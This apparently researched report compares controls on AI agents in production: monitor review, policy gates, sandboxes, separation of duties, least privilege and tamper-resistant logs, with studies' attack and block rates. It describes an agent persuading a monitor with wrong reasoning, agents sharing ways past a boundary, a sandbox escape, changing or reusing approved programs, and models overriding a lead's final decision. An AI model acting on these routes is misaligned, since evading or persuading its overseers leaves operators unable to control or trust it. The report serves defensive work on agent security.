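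Eisenach and colleagues proved that in L3M, no agent can grant itself permissions or create an agent that starts with more permissions than its own, though it can create one with the same permissions. They also proved that, under the default settings, an action always goes to review if L3M can't undo it and no permission limits its reach in advance.

The proofs cover individual checks, but the claim that these checks combine into a safe system is argued rather than proved. The proofs also assume that other parts L3M relies on, including the operating system, work correctly. Nothing forces a company to separate writing code from running it, and an agent can still do any damage its permissions allow. Above all, no proof shows that the approved code is correct or that the reviewer judged it well.

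The reviewer reads the proposed action and the agent's stated reason for it. If the reviewer objects, the agent can withdraw the action, choose a safer one, or defend its choice. A person has to decide only if the two still disagree.

Eisenach and colleagues tested this on 37 computing tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewing the command-line actions of a larger model, Claude Opus 5. The reviewer initially judged about two-thirds of the actions safe. When the agent defended an action after an objection, the reviewer accepted it about nine times in ten. Only 2.4% of reviewed actions would have reached a person.

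This spares people a lot of work, but it is hard to know whether the reviewer was right to give way. Most of the actions were probably harmless, and the agent may simply have explained them well. But Mythos 5 also persuaded a monitor with reasoning that was wrong. If an agent persuades the reviewer to approve an action, the person never sees it. Eisenach and colleagues did not report planting any harmful actions to measure how often this happens.

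Review didn't measurably change how many tasks the agent completed, but it increased model calls by about 85%. L3M can avoid most of these extra calls by giving the agent only tools whose effects L3M can undo or has limited in advance. With only those tools and three attempts at each task, the agent solved 27.0% of the tasks, compared with 41.7% when it had a command line and no review.

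## How much protection do the controls give when combined?

A company would normally use several of these controls at once, so that each can stop some of what the others miss. For *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Jing, an independent researcher, built a system with divided roles, approvals and a sandbox, then tested it with actions that an agent under an attacker's control might attempt. With all the controls in place, the share of attacks that got through fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also blocked 11.1% of legitimate operations.

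### Following one deletion through the system

Suppose the retailer's agent has merged the duplicate customers and wants to delete a temporary file. In Jing's design, the deletion involves four roles:

1. The **planner** drafts a request to delete the file.
2. The **policy gate** compares the request with 17 written rules. It allows the deletion, refuses it, or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
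3. The **executor** checks the approval again, deletes the file and marks the approval as used.
4. The **auditor** reads the records later, on a schedule, and reports anything unresolved, such as an approved deletion with no recorded result.

Each step adds an entry to a log called the ledger. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the ledger. The gate is ordinary software, so it returns the same result whichever model proposed the action. An agent also can't persuade it, as Mythos 5 persuaded Anthropic's monitor.

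Agents usually act by writing commands as free text, and they can write the same deletion in many ways. A gate that checks commands has to predict what each one will do, and it may get this wrong. Jing's system therefore also accepts typed requests, which have separate fields for the operation (chosen from a fixed list), the full file path and any other details. The gate can check these fields directly. A version that accepted only typed requests let through four of 18 attacks, but 18 attacks are too few for a useful comparison. The complete system still accepts free-text commands, so it keeps some of their weaknesses.

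### Approving what will actually run

Typed requests help less when the request is to run a program. Suppose the gate approves "run the clean-up program", and the program changes before the executor starts it. The description still matches the approval, but the retailer would run code that nobody has checked.

The first version of Jing's system had this weakness because it verified only the text of the request. In a test with seven kinds of change, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then made the gate record a hash of the program itself, and made both the gate and the executor recompute it before the program runs. With this check, none of the seven ran.

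The benchmark has 31 cases in which something changes after approval or the agent misuses an approval. Adding the executor's content check raised the number that the system blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). Jing also limited each approval to a single use, and the share of reuse attempts that the system blocked rose from 77.8% to 100%.

The L3M system from Eisenach and colleagues also ties approval to exact content, but this doesn't help if someone withdraws the approval, because the program's hash still matches. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

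Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change should check, at that moment, that a valid approval covers that exact change. In one test, coding agents tried to release 12 bug fixes to production after the owner had revoked their approval. A service that checked only the program released all 12, and one that also checked the approval released none. In 11 of the 12 blocked cases, the agents released the fix to staging instead, which their instructions allowed. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average.

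### How much each control added

Jing wrote 313 cases and fixed them before testing any version of the system:

- 54 legitimate operations
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to get past the rules
- 31 changes after approval and misused approvals
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file

Five of the 122 attempts could not have run on any system, so the attack rates cover 117. Jing compared eight configurations, of which these five show the main steps:

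| Configuration | Attacks that got through | False denials | Changes and misuse after approval blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% | – |
| Simple gate | 43.6% (51) | 0% | 2 of 27 |
| Full architecture | 30.8% (36) | 0% | 19 of 31 |
| Full architecture with content check | 30.8% (36) | 0% | 28 of 31 |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% (9) | 11.1% | 28 of 31 |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. Without it, nearly a third of all the attacks would have succeeded, so the roles and approvals were not enough by themselves.

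Jing added only two controls one at a time, the content check and the sandbox. The full architecture differs from the simple gate in several ways, including typed requests, auditing and safer error handling, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 43.6% to 30.8% came from separation of duties.

Jing counts an attack as getting through if the gate allows it or asks for approval, because an agent might be able to approve its own request. A careful human approver would stop some of the attacks sent for approval, but one who accepts nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop few.

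The complete system did less well against openly dangerous operations. Jing reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which is 17 of the 74 cases, compared with 31.1% for the simple gate. Some of those 17 may also be requests for approval, but a company that quoted only the 7.7% would overstate its protection.

All these rates assume an agent that is trying to cause harm, which is rare in ordinary work. However, the attacks came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent could try something else after a refusal. Jing also did not test agents that work together, although OpenAI's agents did so when they shared ways to get past a boundary.

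### Running the attacks in a real sandbox

The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing used a model of which actions the sandbox would block instead of running every case in the deployed system. To check the prediction, Jing ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox properly, five (7.6%) had an effect.

This close agreement is mostly a coincidence. The model predicted that five of the 94 attacks would have an effect, but a different five did. Three of these only deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and leftover files made a fourth hard to interpret. The fifth was a real escape that deleted a file outside the workspace without any warning. The model did not predict this because it treated a sandbox that blocks writing to a place as also blocking deletion there.

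Jing also ran 88 attacks both with and without the sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 of the 88 (51.1%) that succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only when the sandbox was on. This is the study's best evidence for any single control, because the attacks and the rest of the set-up stayed the same, except that turning off the sandbox also turned off its own approval step. That step had refused only four of the 94 attacks in the earlier run.

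On the first attempt to run the test without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and excluded six attacks that might have done the same.

All of this took place on one Windows computer. In a follow-up, *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) moved the gate to Linux and ran 65 test programs. Of these, 25 had harmful effects without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked none of the eight harmless programs. When Jing gave the same policy to AppArmor, an access control system for Linux, eight of the 25 harmful effects still occurred.

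The gate therefore did better than the operating system's own control on Linux, while on Windows the sandbox was essential. But the perfect score is not surprising, because most of the 65 programs contained actions that the gate had already judged correctly. Jing acknowledges that one person wrote both the rules and the cases, which may share a blind spot. The Linux gate also checks only effects on files, so it could miss harm done over a network.

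### Relying on instructions alone

Jing also tested three models without any enforced restriction, giving them only an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models judged 150 of the cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get past the rules.

These figures make the models look worse than they were, because Jing again counted a request for approval as permission. The models had been told to require approval, so asking for it was arguably the right answer. The Linux follow-up separates the two responses, using 99 cases that the models should have refused:

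| Model requested | Did not refuse | Would have acted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 52.5% |

Most of what the first two "permitted" would have gone to a person. The instruction still failed often with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though Jing reached them through another company's service and kept no proof that these were the models that replied.

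Instructions also worked inconsistently. In the first study, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. Two models also asked for approval of legitimate operations, in 28.0% and 62.7% of their answers.

The models' 94.7% and the full system's 7.7% aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different samples. The models judged 59 attempts to get past the rules, five times each, while the system judged 117 attempts once each. Jing makes the methods more alike by taking each model's majority answer, which gives 89.8% to 100%, but the cases still differ. The gap is large enough that the enforced system is probably much safer, though these data can't show by how much. A fair comparison would test both on the same cases and count requests for approval separately.

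### What protection costs in blocked work

The complete system blocked six of the 54 legitimate operations. The model of the sandbox had predicted 11 blocks, but Jing found that it had misclassified five harmless reads as writes. With so few cases, the true rate of blocked legitimate operations could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

The gate blocked no legitimate operations. The sandbox denied six because it allowed changes only in the current session's folder, while the gate allowed work in a temporary folder and the wider workspace. Giving both the same boundaries should remove some of these denials, although some of the operations would have changed protected files.

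Even a modest denial rate can disrupt long jobs. If each operation had an independent 11.1% chance of being denied, a ten-operation job would have a 69% chance of at least one denial. In practice, denials would cluster in jobs that use the wrong folder, so fewer jobs would be affected. But *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that frustrated users may switch the control off.

An agent that is blocked from one operation may still finish its task in another permitted way. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. Under the limits, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the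 largest drop in success rate and a 21% increase in cost.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions, which can explain a loss of at most 7.9 points. Agents that lost much more must also have failed tasks that were still possible. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them only when something failed. The extra failures mostly came from agents running out of time or submitting wrong solutions, rather than giving up early. Telling agents about the limits in advance might prevent some of this wasted effort, and in Anthropic's Siren test it also made agents less likely to reach outside the sandbox.

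### Comparing other systems

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each tool call. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. For each task, a language model writes a list of permitted calls and the details each call may contain. If the user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send them the summary on Slack, the list might let the agent read emails and message that user, but not send email to anyone. Ordinary software then blocks every call that isn't on the list.

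The agent may need another tool partway through a task, so the language model can propose changes to the list. A program checks whether each change would permit anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that only tighten the rules, but any expansion needs approval. In total, 6% of changes were expansions, so a person would have few decisions to make.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. They approved every expansion automatically in these tests. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, no attacks succeeded.

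Other researchers have found Progent effective too, but with a higher cost in unfinished work. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared three systems on AgentDojo, using adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, a stricter system that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work:

| System | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 (3.8%) | 59 (60.8%) |
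| CaMeL | 0 | 29 (29.9%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 (0.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks as the others. SecureClaw's results suggest that better security doesn't always mean completing fewer tasks, though those results come from its own developers.

The amount of useful work lost also depends on the tasks. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), Progent preserved 93.7% of useful work on one benchmark and 69.2% on another. In *AgentDyn* (2026), an agent using Progent and an older Claude model completed 13.3% of more open-ended tasks. That model might have failed many of them without Progent, but a list of permitted calls is harder to write when nobody knows in advance what a task will involve.

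These tests mostly use attacks that existed before the defence did. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also tried an attack designed with Progent in mind. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attacks and 25.8% without Progent. This is encouraging, but they tried only one such attack, on a small and fairly weak model.

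A low attack rate can also hide unnecessary permissions, because a defence never has to rule on calls that the agent doesn't attempt. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, present each defence with calls that a task doesn't need and measure

leakage = harm weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ harm weight of all unneeded calls tested

A harmless read has a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment a weight of 27. A second measure is the share of necessary calls that the defence allows, since a defence that blocked everything would have no leakage.

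Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent, CaMeL and Claude Code's auto mode. Two had leakage within 0.9 percentage points of each other, but the one that leaked less completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. A company choosing between systems therefore needs to measure both how well each one protects and how much ordinary work it blocks, preferably on the company's own tasks.

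These figures can't be used to rank Jing's system against Progent. Jing starts with a harmful action and tests whether the system stops it. In the Progent tests, the attacker first has to trick the agent into following instructions, which many models resist even without added protection.

### Faults that looked like safety

Jing found four defects in the system, all by running tests and none by reviewing the design. One was that approvals didn't cover a program's content, and another was that an agent could reuse an approval. A third was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request always fail. The system treated these failures as refusals, so a test that included only attacks would have counted the error as an improvement.

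The fourth defect was that the ledger lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It recorded everything when Jing tested one action at a time, but it lost 9.7% of records with two processes and 31.3% with eight. Making the processes take turns stopped the loss, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. A company that runs many agents at once should test its log under the same load, since an auditor can't investigate an action that the log didn't record.

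The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. In Jing's Linux tests, the test programs could write to the log's folder, and in a run without the gate, one program erased 47 records.

Companies often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that later edits are detectable. A hash chain doesn't reveal an action that was never recorded, because the omission leaves no gap in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 missing or invented entries. A hash chain that the agent's own software kept revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

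One remedy is to refuse any action that the system can't record. However, *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that logs are hardest to keep complete when a system is under stress, so this rule could block urgent work. Also, if the system records a decision before delivering it and the delivery fails, the log lists an action that may never have happened.

Another approach is to estimate how many actions are missing by comparing independent logs:

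total actions ≈ (actions in log A × actions in log B) ÷ actions in both

Suppose the agent's log has 80 actions, the database's log has 90, and 72 appear in both. The database's log includes 72 of the 80 actions in the agent's log, or 90%. If it also includes 90% of all actions, there were about 100 actions in total. The two logs together contain 98 different actions, so about two would be missing from both.

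The estimate fails if both logs tend to miss the same actions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) found that its 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time under good conditions, but only 19% of the time when some kinds of action were more likely to go unrecorded. In 277 live runs, intervals based on two ordinary logs contained the true number only ten times. Adding a record of the system's final state made it possible to count the missing actions. The retailer could compare the customer table before and after the job, which would reveal a deleted customer even if neither log recorded the deletion.

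## Should an agent be controlled like an employee, like software, or like neither?

Many controls on staff rely partly on fears and habits that no software enforces. An employee who deletes a customer database may lose their job, and most would ask a colleague first. An AI agent has no job to lose and doesn't always ask, which matters more for some controls than for others.

### How agents differ from staff

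Agents have no reason to fear dismissal or prosecution, so rules that rely on punishment are less effective on them. Separation of duties is also a weaker defence against fraud, because it relies partly on the risk of exposure an engineer takes by asking a colleague to pass a fraudulent change. An agent has nothing to lose by asking another agent. Approval by a person remains more effective because the approver could still lose their job, and enforced restrictions are unaffected because they don't depend on fear of punishment.

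A writer from Redpanda, which builds infrastructure for controlling agents, argues in an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly that the threat of punishment also pushes staff to explain honestly what went wrong. That threat can equally give them a reason to lie, but the writer is right that an agent's own explanation is poor evidence. The writer recommends recording every input, output and tool call somewhere the agent can't alter. Such a record is much easier to keep for an agent than for an employee, so auditing may be stronger with agents.

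Auditing and separation of duties also depend on knowing who did what. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) explains that identity systems are built for long-lived human accounts, while agents are short-lived and may act for many users at once. If agents borrow their users' logins, the log won't show whether an engineer or an agent made a change. The coalition proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to the signature of its current code and model, and checking that identity at every critical operation.

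Least privilege can be stricter for agents than for staff. An employee usually gets permissions for a whole role and keeps them, but an agent's permissions can cover one task and expire when it ends. The O'Reilly article adds that an agent working for someone should have only the permissions that both of them hold:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

Suppose the retailer's agent can change the customer table and read sales figures, while the engineer using it can change the customer table and the payroll. The agent could change only the customer table when working for that engineer.

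Speed and the number of copies multiply each other:

actions before anyone intervenes = agents × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them

In the ten minutes before a colleague steps in, an engineer running two commands a minute would run 20, while fifty agents running 20 a minute each would run 10,000. The speed and number of agents weaken approval gates most, since people read no faster when agents send more requests. Separation of duties is also weaker if copies of the same model fill both roles. Environment isolation works at any speed if the boundary blocks every attempt, but many copies have more chances to find a flaw in it and can share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did. Stopping one agent may also be awkward if it requires revoking a key that a dozen others are using.

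Abdelwahab, of the company that hosted PocketOS's database, argues that a person knows the difference between staging and production, while an agent often doesn't. That weakens controls that depend on recognizing the environment, such as on-screen labels, but not enforced isolation. The human advantage may also be smaller than this suggests. GitLab's engineer knew which server to empty but ran the command on the other one.

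Abdelwahab adds that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by taking further actions based on it. These are practitioners' opinions, and the evidence is mixed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, repeatedly tried to give up on its broken task. A tendency to keep going weakens an approval gate that relies on the agent to ask, but not one that software enforces.

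Agents are also less consistent than staff. They may act differently even when their prompts appear identical, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. A good record is therefore a weaker reason to trust an agent with production than to trust an employee, especially after a change of model. But a company can learn more from testing an agent, because it can repeat the same tempting situation a thousand times before giving the agent any access, which would be impractical with an employee. Even so, models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test.

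### The case for ordinary access control

McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the usual security controls work the same way against an agent as against a person. The article responds to the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations through common weaknesses that a human intruder could also have used, such as weak passwords, reused credentials and an exposed debugging page. Amazon made a similar argument about an outage involving Kiro, saying that a manual change could have caused it too.

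NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes shared credentials, long-lived tokens and overly broad access as old problems that agents will make worse, and recommends building on existing standards to fix them.

The accidents at PocketOS and AWS support this view, since excessive permissions made both possible. But many companies have never applied least privilege strictly to their staff. The O'Reilly article suggests they could tolerate broad access because they had screened people for trustworthiness when hiring. If so, a company that gives an agent the same access as an employee is following ordinary practice but taking a greater risk.

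It is also hard to define narrow access for an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before installation. An agent's needs become clear only when the user states the task. If the user asks for a comment on one bug report, the agent should be able to open that report and write in its comment box, but nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the report, the permissions should change again. By then the agent has read outside text that could contain an attacker's instructions, so software has to be careful about relying on the agent's own account of what it needs.

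Access control also can't determine whether a permitted action is correct. An agent authorised to change the customer table can still mistakenly merge a father's and son's records. McKerchar sees some value in a model's training and instructions as an extra layer of defence.

### Treating the agent as an insider

An insider is someone with legitimate access who could misuse it. Companies reduce this risk by vetting staff before they start, watching for unusual behaviour, giving people a way to raise concerns, and removing access quickly when someone leaves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the idea to agents that an attacker has taken over. Such agents can leak data or disable defences while appearing to work normally.

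One example is an agent that installs security updates and can write to files across a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the employee's do not. In effect, anyone who can give the agent instructions can use its access. Limiting the agent to the permissions it shares with its user would prevent the deletion.

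The O'Reilly article extends the comparison to agents that nobody has attacked. Companies survive with imperfect staff because they limit, monitor and coach them, and the article argues that agents need something similar. But it argues that neither the methods for managing people nor those for managing software are enough. It describes agents as unpredictable like people and able to act as fast and as widely as software, but says they carry out bad plans without objecting. The last claim is too strong, because in the simulated laboratory that Lynch and colleagues built, every model sometimes overrode the project lead's final decision on ethical grounds.

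One insider-risk measure, offering a way to stop or raise a concern, has some experimental support. In Anthropic's replays, a model with a permitted way to end its broken task often used it. The experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests a limit, because the agent there had already objected and been overruled. A way to report problems may help an agent that is stuck, but it won't necessarily restrain one whose objection has been rejected.

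Other insider-risk measures need more adaptation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents trust scores and lowering those scores after unusual behaviour. Unlike a warning sign in one employee, a warning sign in one agent may apply to every copy of the same model, in which case replacing that agent with another copy would achieve nothing.

Agents also fit awkwardly into existing definitions of a security incident. Anthropic and Microsoft both made this point about agents that cause harm using access they legitimately have, according to a Technology Policy Institute (2026) summary of comments sent to NIST. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (the agency responsible for protecting US infrastructure from cyberattacks) defined a separate category, the "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. A control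 incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits.

The deletion at PocketOS would probably count as a control incident, since nobody had asked for it. Harm done by an agent that faithfully carried out a bad instruction or followed an attacker's hidden instructions would not count, so a company that tracked only control incidents would miss it. The agencies also define near misses, which would help a company learn from attempts that its controls blocked.

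### Treating the agent as untrusted software

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats the model as untrusted, or at best as a component that works only some of the time, and uses software outside the model to enforce the limits. Their argument rests on the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. These parts are normally predictable. For example, a processor set to block certain data from running as code will block it every time.

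A model that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests doesn't offer the same assurance, because an attacker can keep trying. With 300 independent attempts, they would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position, drawing on design principles from 1975 such as least privilege. In its proposed system, AgentSandbox, a permanent agent keeps the user's personal details. For each task it uses a temporary agent, which receives only the details the task needs and disappears afterwards. A firewall checks the temporary agent's messages to and from outside services. If a travel website contained hidden instructions, they might mislead the temporary agent, but that agent would have little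 to leak and would not carry the instructions into the next task.

Confinement works whether an agent is mistaken, reckless or under an attacker's control, so a company doesn't have to find out which. Jing's experiments also support confinement, since the sandbox stopped most of the attacks that had got past the other controls.

Software can enforce a rule only where it can identify what an action does. An agent that uses a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and paying a bill is hard to distinguish from closing an advertisement by the clicks alone. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, because their meaning is clearer.

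An agent's instructions are also difficult to separate from the material it reads. Blocking every outside instruction would stop some attacks, but an agent needs to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads code from several sites, and they handle it by tracking where each piece came from and limiting what it can reach. Agents mostly lack reliable ways to do either.

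The O'Reilly article also recommends that software outside the agent enforce its limits, but argues that the agent shouldn't know the controls exist, in case it finds a way around them. It seems better to tell agents the rules while giving them no way to change the enforcement. Models in Anthropic's Siren test were less likely to reach outside a sandbox when they knew its limits, and agents that don't know the limits may waste effort discovering them.

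A company that sandboxes an agent should still consider the model's behaviour, because any useful agent can do some harm with the access it needs. In Siren, Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5, so it would probably do less harm with the same permissions.

### Do agents' changes fail more often?

If agents were as reliable as staff, there would be less reason to restrict them more tightly. Studies of public software projects have had mixed results on whether they are. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merged changes needed fixing more often than people's, while in other studies the result depended on which agent was involved.

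Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects, which removes many differences between projects but doesn't ensure that agents and people had the same tasks. Engineers might give agents the simple repairs and keep the difficult redesigns, which would make agents look more reliable than they are. Engineers might also accept an agent's work on code they don't understand well, which would make agents look less reliable than they are. A fairer comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to agents and people.

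A failure rate per change also leaves out volume:

expected failures = number of changes × failure rate

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month without agents and 500 with them. If agents made all 500, the number needing a fix would rise from about 2 a month to 18 or 19, at the rates Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found (3.7% for agents' changes and 2.3% for people's). Even if the agents were as reliable as people, it would rise to 11 or 12. More than half of the increase comes from making more changes, which also gives reviewers more to read.

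These studies concern finished code, so they provide little evidence of how often agents damage live systems while working. Standards for live systems may also need to be much higher. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Princeton's comments to NIST called for reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% in critical infrastructure. At those rates, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail between once a day and once every 100 days.

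### What official guidance asks for

NIST is writing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of controls to particular kinds of system, but it has not finished the ones for agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses. (A September executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) schedules the volume on agents last and the completion of the series for 2027. Until then, organisations have to decide for themselves how the general controls apply to agents.

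NIST goes further on identity in its August blog post, arguing that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating them. It also recommends containing agents that run on users' own computers, for example in a sandbox. NIST warns that people who are asked for approval too often learn to click "allow" without thinking. It supports this by analogy with attackers who flood people with login requests until they accept one. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides more direct evidence.

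The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers all four controls:

- **Separate identities:** each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't on a trusted register.
- **Separation of duties:** agents should have distinct roles, such as coordinating work, reading data and taking action.
- **Isolation:** high-risk agents should run in separate areas and have no write access to logs.
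- **Human approval:** people should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are.

The guidance gives no measurements of how well these recommendations work on agents, and the tests make some look weaker than others. The guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but Kohli found that nine models were worth only about two independent votes. For high-stakes actions, it also recommends approval by a person, who may miss most dangerous requests unless the approval screen and workload are much better than in Anthropic's experiment.

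The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following this advice would keep agents off many of the live systems where companies already use them. The agencies refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, for help identifying threats, but warn that existing frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents.

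Later guidance responds to the summer's incidents. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to use sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The same month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have people review and approve their actions.

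The October document from NIST, NSA and CISA is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its voluntary practices include least privilege, single-use environments, and network access limited to an approved list where possible. It also tells operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. This approach is closer to treating agents as untrusted software than as staff, although the agencies also want operators to tell agents clearly what is off limits.

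### Who counts as the author or approver?

Financial auditors expect companies to control who changes their programs, and NIST's two-person control assumes two qualified people whom the organisation can hold accountable. With agents, two names in a log may no longer mean that two people examined a change. Suppose the retailer requires one party to write each change and another to approve it, and that engineers don't read their agents' code before submitting it:

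| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People who examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Colleague | Two |
| Agent using the engineer's login | Colleague | One |
| Agent with its own account | Engineer who gave it the task | One |
| Engineer | AI reviewer | One |
| Agent | Another agent that the same engineer started | None |

All five arrangements put two names in the log. An auditor who checks only that the names differ would treat them alike.

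In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves an action, and how to trace the action back to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. They do not resolve either question. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has since published a summary of the replies, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

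In the meantime, a company could treat whoever gave the agent its task as the author of the change and require someone else to approve it. The retailer's engineer then couldn't approve an agent's work on a task the engineer had assigned, even if the agent had its own account. This rule is harder to apply when one agent starts another, so the O'Reilly article recommends carrying the identity of the person who authorised the task through every step, in a record that the agents can't edit.

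It's still unclear whether an AI reviewer can be the approver. An auditor might accept it as an automated control, like a test in the retailer's pipeline. But under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who relies on an earlier year's test of an automated control has to verify that the control hasn't changed. That would be difficult if the model's developer had updated it, and even an unchanged model might not give the same answer twice.
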